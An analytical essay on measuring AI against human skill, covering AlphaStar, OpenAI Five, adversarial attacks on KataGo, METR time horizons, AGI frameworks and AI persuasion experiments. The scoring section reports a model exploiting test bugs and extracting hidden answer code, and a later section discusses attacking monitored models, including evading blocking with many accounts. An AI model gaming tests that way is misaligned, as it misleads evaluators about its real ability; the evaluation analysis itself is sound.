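Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is possible only against an artificial system that is essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history of experiences. Trying to even things out leads to absurd results. A human allowed every aid the machine has could end up using the machine itself, so the same algorithm would choose both sides' moves. Taking away everything in the machine that looks like mere calculation would leave it unable to play.

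Canaan and colleagues mainly dispute the idea that winning a game proves human-level intelligence. A claim about ability at one game can rest on a match that is far from completely fair, as long as the claim states the conditions. They also think unequal matches have value, partly because researchers often later remove some of the machine's advantages, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar.

### AlphaStar's first matches

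Several versions of AlphaStar played people, under different conditions:

| Date | Opponent | Conditions | AlphaStar's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Dario "TLO" Wünsch | One race, one map, view of the whole map | Won 5–0 |
| December 2018, after another week of training | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | The same | Won 5–0 |
| January 2019 | MaNa | View of one screen at a time, seven days of training | Lost 0–1 |
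| From July 2019 | Ranked players online | All three races, four maps, one-screen view, tighter speed limits | Rated above 99.8% of players |
| November 2019 | Serral, a top professional | Version not stated; Serral reportedly without his own equipment | Reportedly won 4–1 |

StarCraft II has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with its own units, and professionals usually specialize in one. Early versions of AlphaStar played only as Protoss against Protoss opponents. TLO specialized in Zerg, although DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says he was also a Grandmaster, the top rank, with Protoss. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players, so his match was the better test.

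Like a human player, AlphaStar couldn't see areas that the game hides, but it received details of every visible unit on the map at once. A human sees one screen of the map at a time and has to use actions to move the camera.

The other main complaint was about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 390. But in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) found that averages are misleading. In the game Korzekwa examined most closely, MaNa was fastest near the start, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where its actions were precise and useful.

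Korzekwa also measured five-second bursts in 15 games between professionals. He couldn't say with confidence that any player exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat, and one player won with a peak of only 215. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. The figures are rough because Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to combat, but he concluded that AlphaStar's speed gave it a large enough advantage to substantially influence the match.

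The two sides also had unequal knowledge. AlphaStar had begun its training by imitating human games, while its opponents had no records of its play. MaNa faced a different agent, with its own strategy, in each game, so what he learned in one was of limited use in the next. In *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a forum thread from that week, one participant wanted professionals to play the same agent several times to see whether its rating would hold up.

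DeepMind then trained an agent that had to control a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game. According to the forum thread, he won through careful scouting and a strong army of Immortals, a unit that did well against the agent's Stalker-heavy army. Korzekwa adds that MaNa exploited the agent's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

Korzekwa suspects that the agent lost mainly because of the camera and too little training. It seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those had lost 94% of their training games against the ones that later beat MaNa. But he doesn't rule out that all the agents shared a flaw and MaNa needed a few games to find it. If so, AlphaStar won 5–0 partly because MaNa was unfamiliar with it.

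DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won the earlier games through better decisions, since the camera agent was rated almost as highly as an agent that saw the whole map. But those ratings came from games against other agents, and the comparison tested the effect of the camera, not of speed.

### The version that reached Grandmaster

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a later version of AlphaStar with stricter limits. It saw the game through an in-game camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds (264 a minute). Vinyals had said the earlier version was limited to 600 a minute, though the two figures may count actions differently. The later version also reacted more slowly. Processing took about 110 milliseconds, and because the program decided in advance when to look next, it waited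 another 370 milliseconds on average.

A professional player approved these conditions. The program could still do a few things that people can't, such as freely selecting units anywhere on the map, but it didn't seem to take advantage of this.

The final version of AlphaStar played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part but didn't know which opponent was the machine. Its ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Under the researchers' rating model, a player with the highest rating would beat one with the lowest about 78% of the time, so AlphaStar's strength depended a good deal on the race it played.

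AlphaStar's ratings with all three StarCraft races were at Grandmaster level and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. About 180 players on that server alone could still have been stronger. The final test also included only 30 games with each race.

Vinyals and colleagues stopped testing an intermediate version of AlphaStar because it had lost its anonymity after 50 games, even though its rating was still rising. They state that their conditions "do not directly measure" how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

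### Training against a league of exploiters

DeepMind did try to prepare AlphaStar for adversarial play during training. Strategies in StarCraft II often form loops, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues instead trained a league of programs with different jobs:

- **Main agents** learned to beat the whole league, including older versions of its members. There was one for each race, and these were the programs that played people.
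- **Main exploiters** trained to beat the main agents. When one beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the researchers added a copy to the league. They then reset the exploiter to a network that imitated humans, so that it could look for another weakness.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that would beat everyone in the league.

The main agents played about a third of their games against current main agents. In most of the rest, they met opponents from the league, with harder ones coming up more often. If a main agent beat an opponent with probability *x*, the chance of choosing that opponent was proportional to

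$$(1-x)^{p}$$

where *p* is a positive number that controls how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. Suppose *p* = 2. An opponent that the agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, and one it beats half the time has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25. The agent therefore plays the harder opponent 25 times as often. It doesn't play at all against opponents it always beats.

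This shifts training from average-case towards worst-case performance. If the agent faced hundreds of opponents chosen at random, losing every game to one exploiter would barely lower its average. The weighting makes that exploiter one of its most frequent opponents.

In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824. A rating alone wasn't enough to judge an agent, however. An agent trained only by self-play was rated 1519, close to one that also played past opponents, but it was much worse at beating its own earlier versions.

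Main exploiters became less successful as the full training run went on. Vinyals and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but the exploiters may instead have got stuck during training. In the nine-round Go experiment, some networks looked robust only because this had happened to their adversaries. AlphaStar's training also penalized departures from human-like play, which presumably made very strange strategies less likely to appear. The league gives some reason to expect AlphaStar to be harder to exploit than a program trained by ordinary self-play, but people might still find strategies that the exploiters missed.

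### The Serral games and AlphaStar's known weaknesses

Players found some of AlphaStar's weaknesses while it was playing online. Korzekwa looked at published recordings of games against accounts that people believed were AlphaStar. These accounts initially won about 90–95% of their games. In the recordings, AlphaStar sometimes trapped itself in its own base with its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single enemy unit, or kept using a plan that wasn't working. An opponent might be able to provoke these mistakes, but the recordings cover only a few games, and AlphaStar's stage of training is unknown, so they don't show how often anyone could do so.

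*Take That, Humans!* reports that DeepMind brought AlphaStar to BlizzCon, the game publisher's convention, in November 2019, and that visitors queued to play against it. Serral, one of the best players in the world, also played. In a StarCraft forum thread (franzji, 2019), one participant wrote that AlphaStar beat him 4–1, citing TLO's messages on Twitter. Another replied that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts. That would be a serious handicap in a game where professionals give hundreds of commands a minute.

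No one in the thread says which version Serral played, and participants disagree about the races. *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, the discussion that proposed the four-stage scale, calls the contest a best of five, which doesn't fit a 4–1 score because a best of five ends after three wins. The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is poor.

A third participant in the forum thread claimed that AlphaStar would fall for the same trap repeatedly and that he could certainly beat it with a surprise attack. The four-stage proposal also says that people could reliably beat AlphaStar with tactics designed for it, and links to one example. Neither reports a series of games against a known version of AlphaStar. Pelrine's wins over KataGo were convincing because they came from such a series.

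### OpenAI Five's version of Dota 2

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the conditions.

The biggest difference from normal Dota was that Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. If no hero appears twice, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million match-ups between two teams of five, while 117 allow about 2 × 10¹⁶. Professionals couldn't use their knowledge of the other hundred heroes, or catch the program unprepared by picking an unusual one. OpenAI also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once.

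OpenAI Five had advantages in what it could see and do. It received the attributes of all visible units at every step, while a human has to click on units and move around the map to collect the same information. Each hero had its own copy of the same network with nearly identical information, so the team had no need to talk. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, somewhat faster than the 250 typical for people responding to something they see. According to Canaan and colleagues, critics of an earlier version had complained that it interrupted spells and combined attacks with a precision that seemed impossible for humans.

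OpenAI's programmers also wrote fixed rules for some of Five's decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items. In that respect Five needed more human help than AlphaStar did. Berner and colleagues believe that Five could eventually have played better if it had learned to make these decisions too.

### What two games can show

Suppose that Five's chance of beating OG in any one game was *q*, and that the two games were independent. The chance of winning both was then *q*². The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *q* at which two wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

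$$q^2 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.16$$

The 2–0 score is therefore compatible with Five having anywhere from a 16% to a 100% chance of winning each game. It doesn't establish that Five was the stronger team, since an equal team would win both games a quarter of the time. But it is good evidence that Five played at OG's level in ordinary play under these rules, because a far weaker team would almost never beat the world champions twice in a row.

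More games of the same kind would narrow this interval. A hundred games against strong teams that had never met Five could show convincingly that it was superhuman in ordinary play. They couldn't establish how it would do in adversarial play, because the calculation assumes that *q* stays the same, and a team that finds a repeatable trick can make *q* fall sharply. Testing for that requires opponents who are trying to exploit a fixed version and have time to practise against it.

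### The public games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play competitive games against OpenAI Five, partly to find out whether unusual play could consistently exploit it. Five played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%.

OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some that people left right after both sides chose their heroes. Leaving these out lowers Five's win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 wins in 4,117 games). The 99.4% is the share of games Five won, though some accounts, and OpenAI's own report in one place, describe it as the share of players Five beat. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, so 99.1% of teams never beat Five.

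The 42 losses were unevenly distributed across teams. Canaan and colleagues report that one team won ten games in a row. If OpenAI's total includes that streak, the other 28 winning teams had at most 32 wins, so no more than four of them won more than once.

Luck can't plausibly explain ten wins in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win its next ten only once in 1,024 attempts, and the average team had a 0.6% chance of winning a single game. It seems more likely that the players had found a method that worked against this program than that they were exceptionally good at normal Dota, since Five had just beaten the world champions. Neither Berner and colleagues nor Canaan and colleagues explain how the team won.

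Most teams had little opportunity to find such a method, because the event lasted only four days and teams played an average of 2.3 games each. The 99.4% figure therefore mostly measures ordinary play and a small amount of adversarial play. It would probably have fallen if the event had continued and the successful team had shared its approach.

Five was also far from perfect play. OpenAI later used the final set-up to train a new version from scratch for two months, and it beat the old one in over 98% of games, which corresponds to a lead of more than 670 Elo points. The new version hadn't trained specifically to beat Five, so this result suggests that Five still had a lot of room to improve at Dota in general.

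### Placing the two programs on the four-stage scale

OpenAI Five probably belongs in the adversarial stage, where a machine beats the best humans in ordinary play but people can win by exploiting it. This placement applies only to the version of Dota with 17 heroes. The claim about exploitation depends on one team's winning streak, which is strong evidence that Five wasn't dominant under adversarial play, whatever method the team used. The evidence that Five was better than the best humans in ordinary play is weaker, because it comes from two games against OG, who might have won a longer match.

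AlphaStar's placement depends on the version. The version that Vinyals and colleagues tested online belongs in the lowest stage because its rating didn't put it above the best humans, though that stage is broad enough to include a program that would beat nearly every StarCraft II player. The December 2018 agents beat a leading professional, but they had a view and speed that no human has, and they played only one race on one map.

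The four-stage proposal puts AlphaStar in the adversarial stage because it beat Serral and reportedly lost to people who used special tactics. That would be right if the BlizzCon version could beat the best players under normal conditions, but five games against Serral, who reportedly didn't have his own equipment, are too little evidence that it could. A rematch on his own equipment would be a better test of ordinary play, and letting him practice against the same agent for a few weeks would test whether he could learn to exploit it.

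## Can general-purpose AI systems be placed on these scales?

Every program described so far plays a single game or a small family of games. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, write software, answer medical questions and argue about politics, so no single match could place them on a scale. Ranking a game program requires a score that both sides accept and a population of rated human players. Testing it in adversarial play also requires an opponent trying to exploit it. Most of the tasks people give language models lack at least one of these.

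### What is missing outside games

Few occupations have anything like a chess rating list. In 2017, researchers compared CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them. It was presumably also better than 99% of all humans, because fewer than 1% are radiologists. Morris and colleagues' levels compare a machine with skilled adults rather than all humans, but four radiologists are far too few to tell whether a program is at the 50th or the 90th percentile of radiologists.

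Agreeing on a score can also be hard. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most tests of AI use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, the goal may change halfway through a project, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

Even automatic scoring can lead to disputes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the task. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the model's result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

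Many tasks, such as summarizing a report, have no opponent. The nearest equivalent of ordinary play is how well a system does on the tasks people normally give it, and the nearest equivalent of adversarial play is how well it does when someone chooses inputs to make it fail.

A general-purpose system can also be at several levels at once. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that the length of task a model can handle will vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results from METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff thought none of the evaluations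 that models designed for them was useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Arbital's objection to the term "human-level" also applies to general-purpose AI systems. Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that by the time a machine has every human skill, it will be far better than people at many of them. The term would then describe only the machine's weakest skills.

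### Strength and effort

A system's strength is how well it performs. Effort is a separate dimension, measured by how much computation, time or money the system needs to perform that well. Games partly control for effort because a clock limits how long each side can think.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. Workers on an online job site average about 64% on a public set of similar puzzles. By score alone, o3 was above the human average, but it tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 a puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5.

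Grace had already distinguished a machine that matches humans at any cost from one that does so for the price of a human. The expensive machine could come years earlier, but she argues that it should be much less exciting economically. For many tasks the delay between the two may be short, because AI prices fall quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. At those rates, the 600-fold gap between $3,000 and $5 would close in a few years.

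METR has proposed a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which combines strength with cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a human and an AI system achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system is the better value. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

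Six AI models then worked on the same problem, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. A model can therefore be a better choice than a human for a small improvement but a worse one for a large improvement on the same task.

### Three frameworks for general ability

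Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with the breadth of general-purpose systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind proposal from March 2026, divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

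Testers would give an AI system a range of private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, each showing what share of the sample the system outperforms. The profile could place a system at the 95th percentile for memory and the 30th for social cognition, for example.

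This settles whom to compare the system with, but it makes the top of the scale fairly easy to reach in specialist subjects. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a radiologist, so a program could outperform 99% of the sample at reading X-rays and still be worse than an ordinary radiologist. According to the proposal itself, a practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

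Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, consider what comes after human-level AI. They use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to outperform large groups of experts in virtually every area of human activity. As a rough standard, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Without a limit on technology, the experts could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

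They also considered a definition much like Branwen's ultrahuman level, under which an ASI would do as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They decided against it, partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if nobody could improve the machine's thinking, people would still have to direct it towards results they found useful.

Behind these definitions is the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence named after two of the paper's authors. It averages a system's results over every task that a computer could simulate:

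$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here *V*(π, μ) is how well system π does on task μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide.

An average like this is a poor measure of adversarial play. A game against a particular adversary is one of the tasks in the sum, but an adversary as complicated as the one that beat KataGo would have an extremely small weight, so a system could lose to it every time and its score would hardly change.

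Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes using the worst result instead. His scale groups tests into families, such as reasoning or tool use, and each family contains several sets of tasks, called batteries. A system's score for family *f* is its lowest score on any battery in that family:

$$F_f(\pi) = \inf_{B \in \mathcal{B}_f} F(\pi, B)$$

If a system scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.40 on three reasoning batteries, its reasoning score is 0.40, the lowest of the three, although its average is about 0.76. To reach a given level, a system must pass a threshold in every family and still pass after testers change the tasks and conditions by a controlled amount. The proposal is theoretical and includes no data from real systems.

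Chojecki's framework comes closest of the three to testing adversarial conditions, but it looks for the worst result only among batteries that somebody has already chosen. Suppose the three batteries for Go were games against professionals, against other programs and against the cyclic adversary. KataGo's score at 4,096 visits would be only about 3%, because it won that share of its games against the adversary. But in 2021 nobody knew the third battery was needed, so KataGo would have looked excellent. The score within a battery is also an average, so a rare failure can go unnoticed there too.

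The DeepMind evaluation protocol includes no opponent, and neither of Genewein and colleagues' definitions requires a system to hold up against people who have studied it. Any of the three frameworks could include adversarial tests, but a high score on those tests would not by itself show dominance under adversarial play.

### How reliable does success have to be?

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, compares models with people by the length of the tasks the models can complete. It is the task length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model gets the same credit for a two-hour task whether it finishes in ten minutes or a day.

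Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The human times come mainly from skilled professionals with about five years' experience, who start with little knowledge of the project. An employee who already knows the project might finish the same work sooner.

The required reliability has a large effect on the horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. METR gets both from a logistic curve, the same kind of curve that the Elo formula uses, with the length of the task in place of an opponent's rating. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve through GPT-5's two figures is approximately

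$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{137}{t}\right)^{0.815}$$

For *t* = 137, the right-hand side is 1, so *p* is 50%. For *t* = 25, it is 4, so *p* is 80%. Extending the curve gives rough horizons for stricter requirements:

| Required reliability | GPT-5's horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 minutes | Curve extended |
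| 99% | 30 seconds | Curve extended |

The last row is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the table shows why the same model can seem very capable to someone who checks all its work but nearly useless to someone who can't check any of it.

A system with a 50% success rate can also fail predictably. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate on these tasks was about half, but it would be close to zero if somebody who knew which tasks it always failed chose only those. The same thing happens to a game program when an opponent learns to steer it into positions it misjudges.

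The horizon doesn't measure how often a model beats people. METR usually calculates the human time from successful attempts only, so a task that most experts failed can have the same length as one they all completed. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that a model is as likely as an expert to complete a two-hour task.

The estimates have become less certain as models have improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the results mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. (Lee gives a later figure of about three hours for GPT-5.) But Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were that long, and METR had often estimated the human times instead of measuring them. METR later warned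 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and its November 2026 update added much longer tasks.

Some critics think the measure also exaggerates what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks inside those companies than the test results suggest. The essay's explanation is that real work is messier. METR, which found that models did worse on messier tasks, makes a similar point about its own tests.

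### One model, two scores

A language model needs other software to do most tasks. This software, called a harness, gives the model information about its surroundings, passes on its actions and manages what it can remember. The same model can therefore get different scores on the same test if testers change the harness.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness that the testers also use for other companies' models, but 95% with a harness that its developer designed to help it keep track of each puzzle.

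Both scores would be valid. The lower one would be better for comparing the model with its competitors, while the higher one would show what it can do with software designed to suit it. KataGo's strength similarly depends on its number of visits, but that is a single setting, which testers can state exactly and increase in steps, whereas two harnesses can differ in many ways at once.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people use it in that form and outsiders often can't separate the parts. The paper acknowledges that a model then appears more intelligent when someone improves its harness, much as a person might with a calculator, so it suggests that people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools. That works for a calculator or a search engine, but software that manages a model's memory has no obvious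 human equivalent.

### Persuasion

Persuasion has no rated players, but researchers can measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute supported the study.

In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI model trying to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders were ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations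 in their careers. They could prepare in advance and win prizes of £1,000.

In the first two experiments, the AI models shifted opinions by 13.9 points relative to the control group, on a 100-point scale. The debaters shifted opinions by 6.0 points less than the models did. In a third experiment, the canvassers shifted them by 5.9 points less than the models. Hackenburg and colleagues report that no individual human persuader outperformed the AI.

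This is good evidence that the models were superhuman at this task under ordinary conditions, at least compared with the kinds of people tested. Experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better, and so might someone the listener already knows. The conversations were between strangers and entirely in writing.

Speed explains much of the models' advantage. In the second experiment, the researchers coached the debaters and also tested AI models that had to write about as slowly and briefly as a human:

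| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The coached debaters roughly tied with the restricted AI. The restriction cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

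The rules slowed the humans somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. But even without those rules, nobody could write 300 words in a second. As with AlphaStar, whether this advantage is fair depends on the claim being made. The result doesn't show that the models choose better arguments than expert debaters, but a political campaign trying to change minds by text message would have no reason to slow its software down.

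The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for it. Compared with a control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who responded again, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The follow-up also found no detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. A machine's lead over people can therefore be much larger immediately after a conversation than months later.

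None of the experiments tested adversarial play, although the coaching somewhat resembled preparation for it. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at important moments. But in the conversations that counted towards the results, the debaters and the AI talked to different people, so a debater who found a weakness in the AI's arguments could not exploit it. A head-to-head debate in front of the same listener would allow this. Researchers could also pay listeners to study the AI's methods and then resist it. The AI's advantage might shrink in either test, or it might persist even against prepared opponents.

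### Does the lesson of Go carry over?

KataGo shows that a system can be excellent on average and very bad in the worst case, and there are good reasons to expect the same of language models. Go has simple rules and an exact definition of winning, yet attackers overcame every defence that researchers tested. A language model accepts almost any text, so an attacker has far more to try, and its developers have to train it without an equally precise definition of a correct answer. People have also repeatedly found inputs that make language models ignore their developers' restrictions, including models that perform very well in ordinary use.

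One objection is that a frozen game program is a poor model of a system that its developers can monitor and update. The cyclic adversary trained against copies of KataGo that never learned from their losses. But a company that runs a language model on its own computers can watch for suspicious behaviour, block the user and fix a weakness after someone finds it.

Monitoring can help a great deal even if it misses most attempts. Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failed attempt gets the attacker blocked with probability *m*. If he keeps trying until he succeeds or is blocked, his chance of success is

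$$\frac{p}{p + m(1-p)}$$

Without monitoring (*m* = 0), he is certain to succeed eventually. With *p* = 1% and *m* = 10%, his chance is about 9%, but it rises to about 85% if he can open 20 accounts and the company doesn't connect them. He might also learn a method from attacks on a similar model elsewhere, as Pelrine did.

Updates may help less than monitoring. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but the researchers then adapted the attack with little extra computation. Updates protect a system only if its developers can fix weaknesses faster than attackers can find new ones. The Go researchers could download each new network and train against it for as long as they liked. Attacking a model that runs only on a company's computers would be harder.

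The right comparison therefore depends on how people can access the model. A company can monitor and change a model that it keeps on its own computers, so results against the frozen version of KataGo probably overstate how easy that model would be to exploit repeatedly. But once a company lets anyone download a model, it can't update the downloaded copies or see how people use them. An attacker can then practise on a fixed copy in private, as the researchers did with KataGo.

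## What do these levels tell forecasters?

If machines usually took about the same time to get from beginner to champion in different games, forecasters could use that time to predict the next case. In 2020 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tried to measure how long this took. For each game, its researchers looked for the first year a program played as well as a human beginner and the first year one was better than every human, then calculated the difference.

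AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from about 800 Elo to above the highest human rating. It counts from 1957, with a program that the roboticist Hans Moravec placed at about 800 Elo, to 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers. Kasparov, the highest-rated human, had a rating of 2851. AI Impacts' summary gives about 11 years of further progress to the best performance as of 2020, but its main text gives at least 14, the gap between 2006 and 2020.

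Both the start and end of the 49-year period are debatable. Moravec gives no source for his figure, and another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. Counting Deep Blue's match win as the end point would move it to 1997. With these alternatives, the crossing took anywhere from 40 to about 56 years. *A closer look at chess scalings* uses the same Swedish list but stops in 2005, with the program Shredder 9. Another problem with the list is that Rybka and Kasparov earned their ratings in different pools of players.

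| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Years between | Later progress, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | At least 14 years |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | 30 or more | At least 3 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | 1956–61 | 1994 | 33–38 | 13 years, to the proof of 2007 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | At least 2 years |

The first Go program dates from 1968, and nobody knows how well it played, so the crossing could have taken up to 49 years. The end date has better support than AlphaGo's three wins over Ke Jie. AI Impacts points out that a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. Under the Elo formula, odds multiply. If the earlier version had even an 11% chance of winning a game against Ke, the later version's odds against him would be

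$$\frac{89}{11} \times \frac{11}{89} = 1$$

or an even chance. This reasoning assumes that results are transitive, which is reasonable for ordinary play but fails for KataGo and its adversary.

The evidence for draughts is thinner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies partly on a story that IBM's share price jumped after a 1956 demonstration to infer that AI played at beginner level. Its end date for the crossing is the 1994 rematch, in which Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley before he withdrew, so Chinook had not shown that it was better than him.

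StarCraft's end date is even weaker. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, ends the period with AlphaStar's win over MaNa, who finished about 13th in that year's professional circuit. He calls this superhuman in his table but claims only a high professional level in his text. The start date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs and is for the original game, but AlphaStar played the sequel. The 20 years therefore cover two games and end below the level of the best humans.

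The spread is wider outside board and video games. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in only three years, although that range is narrower than beginner to champion. Few other cases exist. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index marked as a stub, lists these four games and one medical task, detecting diabetic eye disease. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an attempt to add more. Its author changed direction, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so there was no date for when AI reached beginner level.

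### From beating a champion to withstanding exploitation

AI Impacts' crossing times end with superhuman ordinary play. A second interval runs from the first defeat of a champion to dominance under adversarial play:

| Game | First defeat of a champion | Dominance under adversarial play | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Between 2006 and 2022 | 9 to 25 years, closed as far as anyone knows |
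| Go | 2016 | Not shown | Open, after at least 8 years |
| StarCraft II | 2019 at the earliest, under doubtful conditions | Not shown | Open, with an uncertain start |

The chess interval depends on how hard people must have tried to exploit the machine. The earliest date is Kramnik's loss to Deep Fritz, and the latest is the correspondence final that ended in 2022, which is much stronger evidence.

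For Go, the figure of 8 years runs from AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol to the May 2024 KataGo network, which a trained adversary could still beat. The interval may have closed since then without anyone testing it. In 2021, before anyone was known to have exploited KataGo, a forecaster could reasonably, but wrongly, have recorded the interval as closed after five years at most.

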